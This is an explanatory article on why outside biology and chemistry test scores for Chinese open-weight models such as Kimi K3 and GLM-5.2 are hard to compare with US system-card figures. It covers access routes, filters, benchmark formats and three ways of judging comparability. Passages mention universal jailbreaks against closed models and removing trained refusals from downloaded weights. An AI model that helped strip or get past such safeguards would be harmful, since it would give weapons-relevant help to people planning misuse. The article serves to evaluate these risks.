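# Why outside biological and chemical test results for Chinese AI models are hard to compare with US system-card figures

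## What the tests measure and how testers reach the models

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) release large language models that anyone can download. Outside organisations test these models for knowledge of biology and chemistry that could help someone make a weapon. US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run similar tests on their own models and publish the results in a system card, a document reporting a model's safety and capability tests at release. For the Chinese models, there are often no developer results to compare with the outside ones. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed documents from eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found nothing from DeepSeek or Alibaba to show whether either had run biological risk tests.

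Readers see one percentage for a Chinese model and another for an American one, with no stated reason to think that the two measure the same thing. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, August 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 answered 88.9% of a set of biology questions correctly. Four months earlier, SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention, had given a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 52.0% on a different set. These figures do not show that Kimi K3 knows far more biology, because the two tests differ greatly in difficulty and the testers accessed the two models under different conditions.

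### Open weights and routes of access

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine its answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download and run the model. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send questions to it.

Testers can reach an open-weight model in four ways. They can use the consumer app, or they can use the developer's API (application programming interface) to send questions from their own software to the developer's servers. They can also send questions to a third-party host, a company that runs the published weights and sells access to them, or download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Testers can reach a closed model only through the developer's app or API, sometimes via a cloud provider, unless the developer grants special access.

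Which safeguards apply in a test depends on how the tester reaches the model. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, so downloaded copies include them. System-level safeguards, which do not come with downloaded weights, are filters and classifiers around a hosted model. They can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much detail a careful tester has to give about model access. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API or a third-party host. It warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially on safeguards. It reached the American models through cloud services. It tested their safeguards in the public configuration, but for capability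 tests it used versions unavailable to the public, with system-level safeguards switched off. Model-level safeguards stayed on throughout.

Agarwal tested Kimi K3 both through Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and through a third-party host that ran the official weights without one. On the filtered service, 93.1% of the biology questions came back with an empty answer, so that result mostly reflects the service and is almost no evidence of what the model knows.

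### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures whether a model can give correct answers or complete a task. A safeguard test measures whether a model or service declines requests it should decline. Someone worried about misuse would want low scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and high refusal rates on dangerous requests.

A high score is good on some safeguard tests and bad on others. CAISI measures how often a model complies with sensitive biological requests, so a high figure means weak protection. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models in the comparison and less often than the other Chinese models. Another model grades each response as compliant or not, and a separate measure counts relevant keywords in the response. CAISI describes the test as one of "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed but wrong answer would still count against the model.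 On SecureBio's safeguard test, BioTIER, a higher score is better. It has 542 prompts, some that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse and the rest that it should answer. A model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones but fail all the harmless ones.

Press reports can mix results about capability with results about safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relayed both kinds of findings on GLM-5.2 from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. On capability, the model was only a few months behind leading US models on cyber and biology tasks. On safeguards, it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received (those with both beneficial and harmful applications).

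Capability tests and safeguard tests interfere with each other, since a refusal on a capability test can look like ignorance. Testers therefore often ask a developer to switch off its filters, but safeguard results from such a session don't describe the public product. SecureBio had this problem with GPT-5.5, which refused fewer of the harmful BioTIER prompts than GPT-5.4 had. Only the GPT-5.4 figure included OpenAI's safety classifiers, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave in public use. SecureBio separated the two kinds of test for a later model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers capability tests run without the API-level safeguards and BioTIER tests run after the limited release.

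### Three recurring capability tests

Ho and Berg found that three publicly described tests appeared most often in developers' biological risk sections: the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on their own lab experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 in text only. A question typically describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In the multiple-response format, a model has to select all the correct options. With five options, for example, there are 31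 possible combinations of one or more, so a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time. The questions can also be asked in an open-ended format, and a model that cannot read images can take only the 101 text questions, so a result labeled only "VCT" leaves some doubt about which format and questions were used.

Scores on such tests mean little without an expert baseline, the score that human specialists get on the same material. On VCT, virologists averaged 22.1%, although they could use the internet and answered only questions in their declared specialities. That looks low for people at the top of their field. SecureBio explains that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts match that consensus less often than expected. OpenAI's o3, the leading model when the test came out, scored 43.8% on the whole test. A fairer comparison uses the same questions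 each virologist answered, and on those o3 beat 94% of the virologists. GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, beat all of them. SecureBio also cautions that VCT does not measure hazard as such, since every technique in it is a standard method with everyday beneficial uses.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is an easier test with a simpler format. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) commissioned four-option questions on topics close to dangerous knowledge and removed whatever their experts considered sensitive. The test has 1,273 biology questions, 408 chemistry questions and a third part on cybersecurity. Random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. Under this simple assumption, Kimi K3's 88.9% corresponds to knowing about 85%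 of the answers, and a score of 52% would correspond to knowing 36%. Even Zephyr-7B, a small open model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 65.5% on the biology part.

In the original WMDP scoring method, Li and colleagues compared the numerical scores (logits) that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as its answer. One letter always scores highest, so the model cannot refuse. A tester who instead reads written replies from a hosted service may get a refusal or a blank. Two WMDP percentages can differ for this reason alone. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps.

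LAB-Bench (Rodriques, 2024) is a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions that tests general biology research skills, not dangerous ones. The questions come from FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific research. The eight categories include searching the literature, reading figures, handling DNA and protein sequences, finding errors in laboratory protocols and planning the cloning of genes. FutureHouse withheld a fifth of the questions to check whether models had been trained on the public ones. The comparison with humans favours the humans in one respect, because they could use any tools except AI chatbots, while the models had none. It may favour the models on the cloning questions, because many human participants found those too laborious to finish.

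Each LAB-Bench question includes the option "Insufficient information", so Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a ready-to-run version of the test, reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. Coverage is the share of questions on which it chooses something other than "Insufficient information", and precision is the share of those it gets right. For example, a model that chooses "Insufficient information" on 28 of the 108 public protocol questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right has 75% precision, 74% coverage and 56% accuracy. A table that listed its 75% precision beside another model's accuracy would mislead readers.

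The successor test, LABBench2, has almost the same name as the original but mostly requires open answers. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, found that models scored 26 to 46 points lower on the new test than on the original.

### What lies behind a single score

Besides the test, a reported percentage depends on choices that tables of results usually leave out. One is the checkpoint, or saved set of weights, because developers save many under one product name. They may also quantize the model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it costs less to run. CAISI ran a quantized GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version, and then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that nothing had gone wrong. Scores also depend on the prompt, which is the text around the question. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower when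 CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Sampling settings control how much randomness goes into each answer. A scaffold is the software that gives the model instructions, repeated turns and tools such as web search. Elicitation is the tester's effort to draw out the model's best performance, including how long it may reason. The grader may be an answer key, a rubric, a person or a second model. Testers can count refusals as wrong answers or exclude them to get a refusal-corrected score.

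The two figures from the beginning differ on nearly every one of these points.

| Component | GPT-5.5: 52.0% | Kimi K3: 88.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Second of two pre-release checkpoints | Publicly released weights |
| Precision | As OpenAI served it | MXFP4, a low-precision format |
| Route of access | Early access from the developer | Third-party host |
| Safeguards | Model-level on, API filter off | Model-level on, no filter at the host |
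| Prompt | Questions with images where needed | Text questions, one turn each |
| Sampling | At least ten runs | Host's default settings |
| Tools | None; a question-and-answer test | None |
| Effort | Very high reasoning setting | Reasoning switched off |
| Test | VCT, 322 questions | WMDP biology, 1,273 questions |
| Grader | Answer key; all correct options needed | Answer key; one letter |
| Refusals | None occurred | Raw accuracy, no correction |

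### Who does the testing, and how much of it is chemistry

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first large evaluation in September 2025, which covered three DeepSeek models, four American models and 19 tests. Because the announcement presents the work as a contest between American and "adversary" AI, there is reason to read CAISI's methods as well as its headlines. The GLM-5.2 assessment describes its methods in enough detail to do so.

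SecureBio tests both American and Chinese models, sometimes before release. Its public dashboard covers nine companies and more than a dozen measures, and SecureBio states that it runs every model through a standardised pipeline with "identical configurations". The dashboard is therefore the most useful place to find two figures from the same source. SaferAI and individual auditors such as Agarwal work on a smaller scale. Agarwal did his audit alone and published many of his logs, but not the item-by-item answers behind Kimi K3's biology score.

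The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests Chinese models, but its published comparisons of open-weight and closed systems, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), cover cyberattack skills and give no biology or chemistry figures.

Chemistry gets very little attention. VCT, LAB-Bench and SecureBio's other main tests cover biology, and Agarwal ran only the biology part of WMDP. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, chemistry appears only in two general science tests, GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience, which mix it with physics and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, against 90.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5, but these scores cover graduate-level science as a whole and don't measure knowledge of chemical weapons. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* does track chemical risk separately,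 and describes an early rise and later fall for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, another Chinese model family. But it uses a risk index, which has no counterpart among the accuracy figures in a system card. The main public test for chemical risk is still the set of 408 chemistry questions in WMDP, and most of the evidence on whether outside results match US system cards is about biology.

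## Three views on whether the results can be compared

People who use these results disagree about when it is fair to compare a Chinese model's figure with an American model's. Some accept the comparison if the same tester used the same procedure on both models. Others think any single figure is misleading and want testers to publish a range. A third group cares mainly about how much each model could help someone planning harm.

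People who hold these three views can accept the same numbers and still disagree, because they want to measure different quantities. The score of model *m* can be written as *S*(*m*, *c*), where the configuration *c* is everything besides the model that affects the score, such as the test, the grader, the filters and the reasoning setting. An outside result for Kimi K3 and a system-card result for GPT-5.5 differ in both *m* and *c*, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two scores comes from the models.

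### One tester, one procedure

On the common-procedure view, a comparison is fair when only the model changes. The comparison should measure *S*(A, *c*) − *S*(B, *c*), the difference between the scores of models A and B under the same test procedure *c*.

The best argument for this view is that shared errors cancel. Suppose model A would score 60% and model B 50% under ideal conditions, and a clumsy prompt lowers each score by 8 points. The measured scores, 52% and 42%, are both too low, but the gap is still 10 points. So the tester has to use the same procedure for both models, but it doesn't have to be perfect. When the figures come from two different testers, the errors may not cancel, because one tester's prompt may lower scores by 8 points and the other's may not lower them at all.

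SecureBio makes the clearest claim of this kind about biology, saying that its public dashboard uses identical configurations. The dashboard's announcement does not list which settings SecureBio holds fixed, and some can't be the same for every model. For instance, a text-only model cannot take VCT's image questions. Testing every model the same way is also of little use if one model has trained on the questions. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the rest. It gives developers only summary statistics, so they cannot tune a model to particular tasks.

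As a further protection, CAISI committed to its overall set of tests before it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, so it could not pick those on which the model did badly. The choice of tests made a large difference. In DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it resembled GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI also controlled the scaffold and the token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during a task.

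The eight-month figure is weak evidence about biology, however, because none of the nine tests deals specifically with dangerous biology. On the general science test FrontierScience, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 72% and GPT-5.5 at 79%. The gaps were much wider on other tests. On a set of cybersecurity challenges, for example, CAISI put DeepSeek at 32% and GPT-5.5 at 71%.

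"The same configuration" can also mean the same rule for choosing settings, as in CAISI's procedure. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, including maximum reasoning, and ran GPT-5.5 at OpenAI's "xhigh" level. That seems reasonable, but errors cancel only if they are equal for both models. If a procedure lowers model A's score by 2 points and model B's by 14, ideal scores of 60% and 50% become 58% and 36%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 22. GLM-5.2 scored lower in mathematics without Z.ai's recommended prompt, which suggests that unequal errors are a practical concern.

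Even if the errors do cancel, the argument applies only to results from the same tester. It supports comparing two models on SecureBio's dashboard, but not comparing a dashboard figure with one from OpenAI's system card, which is the comparison many readers make.

### A range instead of a single score

Agarwal, who audited Kimi K3 under the name Anzen Research, concluded that "single-point summaries are not stable enough for policy use". He wants testers to report the spread of results and say which bound each configuration estimates. On this range view, testers should measure the set of values that *S*(*m*, *c*) takes over a stated list of configurations and note what a reader can infer from each.

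Agarwal treats his results from Moonshot's filtered service, where reasoning was on, as a lower bound on how often the model misbehaves. He calls his results from the third-party host, where reasoning was off, a less filtered estimate, and warns that neither configuration gives an upper bound. Some of his measures of behaviour changed several-fold between the two configurations.

The case for a range is strongest when the ranking of two models depends on the setting. If model A beats model B with reasoning on but loses to it with reasoning off, a common procedure gives a ranking that is correct for only one setting, and readers may take it as a general fact about the models.

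Even with a common procedure, it can be unclear whether a test compares models or whole services. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent the same protein-design prompts to 19 models, with one system prompt and five trials per question. This meets most of the conditions of the common-procedure view, yet they concluded that the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models are best read as a property of the whole service, including any filters, and not of the weights alone. Separating the effect of the weights from that of the rest of the service would take tests that isolate each part. Their argument is about an American company's API, so extending it to Chinese services is an inference, though the blank answers from Moonshot's filtered service also suggest it.

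Ranges also have problems. Agarwal changed the host, the reasoning setting and the filter together, so we can't tell from his two results which change moved the score. A range also tends to widen as the tester tries more settings, so a model tested under ten settings will tend to look less stable than one tested under two, even if it isn't. And a policymaker can't rank two models whose wide ranges overlap, though someone who holds the range view would answer that in such a case there may be no ranking to give.

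### What a person intent on misuse could obtain

On the misuse view, the quantity to measure is the most help that someone planning harm could get from a model. In the notation above, this is the highest value of *S*(*m*, *c*) over the configurations within that person's reach, where *S* now means useful help. For a closed model, those configurations are the services the company offers, including their filters, plus any methods that get past the filters. For an open-weight model, they include every way of running the weights, even with the trained refusals removed.

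The Next Web quoted Henry Papadatos of SaferAI: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A model a few months behind the best could be the most useful to a wrongdoer if the best models refuse to help. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall likewise treats the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign that safeguards controlled by developers have limits.

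CAISI reasons in a similar way about its own safeguard results for GLM-5.2. It says they "provide a lower bound" because they measure how easily someone could misuse the model "through prompting alone", while a person with the weights can remove the refusals. The bound applies to the ease of misuse, not to how much biology GLM-5.2 knows. It also means that bars for open-weight and closed models in the same CAISI chart need different readings. A determined user could do better than the prompt-only result for any model by finding a better prompt, but that user could also change the model itself only if it is open-weight, as GLM-5.2 is.

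At least one American developer has applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the weak safeguards on Z.ai's next model significantly increase the capabilities "available to malicious actors". They added that defenders can use the same capabilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the finding does not carry over to biology, but it is the kind of conclusion that people who hold this view aim to reach.

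What a wrongdoer could obtain is hard to measure, partly because it depends on who the wrongdoer is. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 1.4 terabytes at about half a byte each in its low-precision format. That is far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so a person without a cluster of specialised chips would have to rent one or use a hosting service. Safeguards on closed models can also fail. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past safeguards on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can patch a closed model after such a discovery, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

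A score on a question-and-answer test is also only a rough measure of how much a model helps people in practice. Measuring that directly would require a trial comparing people who work with the model to people who have only a web search. Testers can get somewhat closer by training a model further to find its worst case, but that still measures the model rather than what a person achieves with it.

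An organisation can hold more than one of these views, depending on the question. SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the ones the public will use. It also asks developers for versions without filters or safety training, to learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed. It discloses which configurations it had. CAISI likewise uses different filter settings for capability tests and safeguard tests.

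### Published views from China

None of the companies behind DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM appears to have published a position on whether outside biology tests of its models are fair. Four days before the date of his audit, Agarwal invited Moonshot to respond, and he was still waiting for a reply when he published. Z.ai did not answer TechCrunch's questions about GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

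DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, for an outside assessment, published in November as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI had sent a delegation to brief OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results for a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and says that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Those review terms were stricter than SecureBio's, which let developers see reports before publication to point out confidential information. The commission shows that DeepSeek will accept testing by an outsider of its choice, but not what it thinks of CAISI or SecureBio.

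The nearest thing to a published objection comes from the magazine *Wenhua Zongheng*, in its introduction to a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on the risks that Chinese AI poses to US security. Huxiu reprinted the translation in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The report's evidence includes a VCT score of 38.6% for DeepSeek-R1, against a human average that the article gives as 22.6%, half a percentage point above SecureBio's own figure. The magazine warns readers that the report reflects American conjecture, not objective fact, and argues that such talk of threats ultimately serves to lobby for the suppression of China. It objects to how CNAS uses the evidence but does not criticize the virology score or how SecureBio obtained it.

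One CNAS recommendation that does bear on measurement is for the US Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major model release. CAISI completed its assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2 was released. Three days would leave little time to try several configurations, let alone find the best performance a determined user could get.

### One pair of models, three rankings

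The three views can lead to different rankings of the same two models. In a hypothetical example, a closed model and an open-weight model take the same biology test. Everyone accepts the answer key, and refused or blocked answers count as wrong.

| Configuration | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on, no filter (testers only for the closed model) | 60% | 52% |
| Reasoning off, no filter (testers only for the closed model) | 44% | 50% |
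| Developer's public service, reasoning on, filter active | 10% | 35% |
| Weights run by the user, reasoning on, refusals removed | Not possible | 55% |

Someone who holds the common-procedure view would use the first row, which puts the closed model ahead by 8 points. Someone who wants a range would read down the columns. The open-weight model's range of 35% to 55% lies inside the closed model's range of 10% to 60%, so neither model leads in every setting. Someone concerned with misuse would compare the most that a member of the public could obtain from each model. That is 10% from the closed model and 55% from the open-weight one, so they would worry much more about the open-weight model.

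Everyone in this example accepts the same numbers, but new facts could still change the last ranking, which assumes that the closed model's filter holds. The filter lowers that model's score by 50 points, to 10%, so a person who could recover a share *q* of those points would score 10 + 50*q*. That exceeds the open-weight model's 55% only if *q* is above 0.9, which means recovering more than nine in ten of the correct answers that the filter blocks.

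### Where the views part

A common procedure requires both models to take the same test with the same grader. Someone concerned with misuse might accept two different tests if each closely reflected the help a wrongdoer would need, and might reject a shared test that did not.

Testers also have to decide whether "the model" means the developer's hosted service or the downloaded weights. Under the range view, they can use both if they label each. Under the misuse view, the weights matter more for an open model because a wrongdoer can choose to use them. For a closed model, the public service is the natural starting point.

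That choice affects how to count refused and blocked questions. Counting them as wrong makes sense to measure what the public can get from a service, while leaving them out makes more sense to measure what the model knows. If they are left out, the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set.

Whether results can be compared also depends on how closely the model versions and dates match. Even with the same test procedure, a comparison is much less useful if one result comes from an early checkpoint and the other from the finished product. An old open-weight model still matters for misuse after its developer has replaced it, because people can keep their copies.

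Sampling settings, reasoning modes and chance can all change a score. Someone who favors common procedures would fix the settings and report the remaining error, while Agarwal would vary them and publish the spread of scores. The two approaches could lead to different conclusions about whether a gap of a few points is meaningful.

Testing every model the same way is also a different standard from trying to get the best performance out of each one. The same prompt, tools and budget may draw out more of one model's ability than another's. A wrongdoer would use whatever works best with the model at hand.

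A final question is whether results from several tests can be put on one scale, and whether that scale can express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. Such a scale depends on common test procedures, and the gap would vary with how the models were configured. For someone concerned with misuse, the date when an open-weight model first reaches a dangerous level of skill matters more than how far ahead American models are by then.

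## Whether the tests and the graders match

A common procedure requires at least the same questions, graded in the same way. Most of the biology figures that readers compare don't meet that condition. US developers increasingly use tests that outsiders cannot run, while outside testers have examined Chinese models with a mix of older public tests, general science exams and their own private tests.

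### What US developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, divides the biology tests into three groups. Two match capability levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. A model is rated High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one or do all the engineering without a human. The third group consists of "additional informational assessments". OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two models in the card, as High for biology and chemistry. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High-level tests and a little better on the Critical-level tests.

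Several tests in OpenAI's new system card have no public version. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Given an experiment and a hypothesis, the model estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, such as predicting protein stability, and OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately. In a simulation by Sequitur Research, the model has to carry out several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without further guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on that test would be worrying.

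An outside tester cannot score GLM-5.2 on Bio-Probe unless OpenAI shares the test material. OpenAI could itself run the test on GLM-5.2, much as Anthropic studied the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes in more detail how the company tests for the High level. The scores below are not adjusted for refusals, which lower them.

| High-level test | Questions | Answer format | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
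|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 322 | Select every true statement | 31% | 55.78% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | Short written answer | 54% | 41.36% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 60 | Choose one of four options | 80% | 63.33% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Short written answer | 36.4% | 48.44% |

The expert thresholds in this table are calculated in different ways. The virology threshold, 31%, is roughly the 80th percentile, the score that one virologist in five would beat. The ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench thresholds are also 80th percentiles, but from groups of only 19 and 12 scientists. The 80% threshold for tacit knowledge is the score experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer. SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, usually uses the average virologist's score of 22.1%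 as the threshold instead of 31%. A model that scored 28% would therefore be better than experts by SecureBio's usual standard but worse by OpenAI's.

Most of the Critical-level results are not percentages. In one test, GPT-6 Astra predicted how well variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would package their genetic material, and OpenAI compared its ranking of the variants with laboratory measurements. Astra scored 0.528, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship, which was below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. In another, Astra predicted which mutations would appear as bacteria-infecting viruses evolve alongside their hosts' DNA. Lower scores are better on this test, and Astra's 13.13 did not meet the threshold of 9.40. No outside test of a Chinese model has produced a figure comparable with either score.

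Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 and the more serious CB-2. In September Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. The June card for the previous versions, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), includes VCT among its CB-1 evaluations. The *SecureBio* entry in a guide to the earlier Claude Mythos Preview card lists VCT along with long, multi-step virology tasks, a test involving DNA order screening, and a set of "creative biology" questions. Of these, only VCT has a close counterpart in OpenAI's cards.

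### How much of the testing consists of benchmarks

In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted how many of each developer's biological risk tests were benchmarks, by which they meant closed-ended questions with automatic marking. The share was 40% at Anthropic (four of ten tests for Claude Opus 4), 50% at OpenAI (two of four for o3 and o4-mini) and 80% at Google DeepMind (four of five for Gemini 2.5 Pro). These percentages are based on very few tests and depend on how the tests are counted. Ho and Berg treated four parts of LAB-Bench as a single test, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 54%.

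The other tests included attempts by experts to draw out dangerous information and trials of how much a model helps people plan. Ho and Berg found that readers could easily compare only benchmark results across companies, because developers disclosed so little about the other tests. Ho and Berg could not even work out the range of possible scores for one Anthropic trial.

That count is now 18 months old. By the same definition, two of the four High-level tests in the GPT-6 Astra card are benchmarks, meaning sets of closed-ended questions. That is the same share as for o3. None of the four current Critical-level tests is a benchmark, so the share is a quarter if both levels are counted.

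By June 2025, many of the public benchmarks were saturated, meaning scores were so close to the maximum that the tests could barely distinguish between strong models. Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated, but not VCT, where the best score was 43.8%. Anthropic had called VCT saturated because its model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since a test can still distinguish between two models after both have outscored the experts.

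Saturation tends to make Chinese and American models look closer than they are. If 5% of a test's questions have faulty answers, two models with very different skills may both score near 95%. Kimi K3's 88.9% on WMDP biology leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Developers have moved to harder private tests partly for this reason, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests in the table above because they may be close to saturation.

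Ho and Berg observed that, apart from saturated public tests, people rarely learn how one company's model does on another company's test. The newer tests could separate the models better, but their results are usually available for only one side of the comparison.

### What outside testers ran on Chinese models

The main outside results have few close counterparts in the US cards.

| Tester | Chinese model | Test | What raises the score | Nearest result in the GPT-6 Astra card |
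|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | Kimi K3 | WMDP biology | Choosing the right letter | None |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | LAB-Bench and BioMysteryBench | Correct answers | ProtocolQA, in a different format |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Private biology requests | Complying, and giving detail | Refusal tests, with a different scale |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General science tests | Correct answers | None in the biology section |
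| SecureBio | Several models | VCT | Selecting exactly the right statements | The virology test |

SaferAI's work on GLM-5.2 is the closest to an ordinary capability comparison, because SaferAI gave the same biology tasks to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But LAB-Bench's public questions have been available since 2024, and GLM-5.2's lag of a few months on those tasks doesn't show how it would do on OpenAI's newer troubleshooting tests.

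Published accounts differ on how often the models refused SaferAI's biology tasks. The Next Web stresses that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology or cyberattack tasks and contrasts it with Claude Opus 4.7. According to another summary of the study, none of the three models refused a biology task. Both accounts could be true, because Claude's refusals might all have come from the cyberattack tasks. The second account is plausible at least for LAB-Bench, since a model has little reason to refuse questions about ordinary laboratory work. If it is correct, GLM-5.2's lack of refusals on biology tasks does not show that its safeguards are weaker than those of the American models. Confirming this would require refusal counts for each model on each type of task.

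CAISI's private biology test has a different problem, which is that compliance rates and accuracy scores can't be converted into each other. Suppose two models each receive 100 sensitive requests. Model A answers all of them but gets only 40 right, while Model B refuses 50 and answers the other 50 correctly. Model A has the higher compliance rate (100% against 50%) but the lower accuracy over all the requests (40% against 50%).

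CAISI's additional count of relevant keywords doesn't solve this. A long answer may mention every expected term but be wrong about how they fit together, and a short, correct answer may use only a few of them. The count does help to show whether a model gave a substantial reply or only appeared to comply, which is useful for judging safeguards. CAISI's result should therefore be compared with other safeguard tests rather than with a VCT score.

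### Questions that a text-only model cannot take

GLM-5.2 reads only text, so it cannot take the figure-reading questions in LAB-Bench, and on VCT it is limited to the 101 text questions.

For a model that reads images, the full VCT score is a weighted average of its text score *t* and its image score *i*, (101*t* + 221*i*)/322, so image questions make up more than two-thirds of the total. Suppose an American model scores 60% on text and 48% on images, for a full score of 52%, and a text-only Chinese model scores 56% on the text questions. Someone who compares the published 52% and 56% will think the Chinese model is 4 points ahead, but it is 4 points behind on the text questions, which both models took.

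These numbers are invented, and the error could run the other way if the American model were better with images. Readers can't tell the direction of the error from the published full score. GPT-6 Astra's 57.8% on SecureBio's run of VCT is arithmetically compatible with any score from 0 to 100% on the text questions. To fix this, the tester would have to report the American model's score on the same 101 questions, along with an expert baseline for them.

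Counting the image questions as wrong would be worse, because a text-only model that answered every text question correctly would score 101 out of 322, or 31.4%, just above OpenAI's expert threshold of 31%. A tester could also replace each image with a written description, but the person writing it would do part of the model's work by deciding what was important in the picture.

The Center for a New American Security cited a score of 38.6% for DeepSeek-R1, which is also a text-only model. That is higher than the 31.4% maximum, so it cannot be a score on the full test with image questions counted as wrong. It is probably a score on the text questions alone, and 39 correct answers out of 101 would give 38.6%. The human average beside it comes from virologists who answered both text and image questions, so the comparison between the model and the experts mixes two sets of questions.

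Newer tests have the same problem. OpenAI reports that 53% of the tasks in LifeSciBench, a set of research tasks by 173 scientists, require the model to use at least one attached file or web reference. Some attachments are tables or DNA sequences, which a text-only model could read in the right format. It could therefore attempt some of these tasks, but its results would depend heavily on how the tester converted the files.

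### Names and versions

The same test can appear under several names, and different tests can have almost the same name. OpenAI calls VCT "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology". Ho and Berg note that Google DeepMind has reported it under an earlier name, VMQA. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science model, lists "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", which appears to be the same test. A reader searching the cards for "VCT" would miss some of the results that are easiest to compare.

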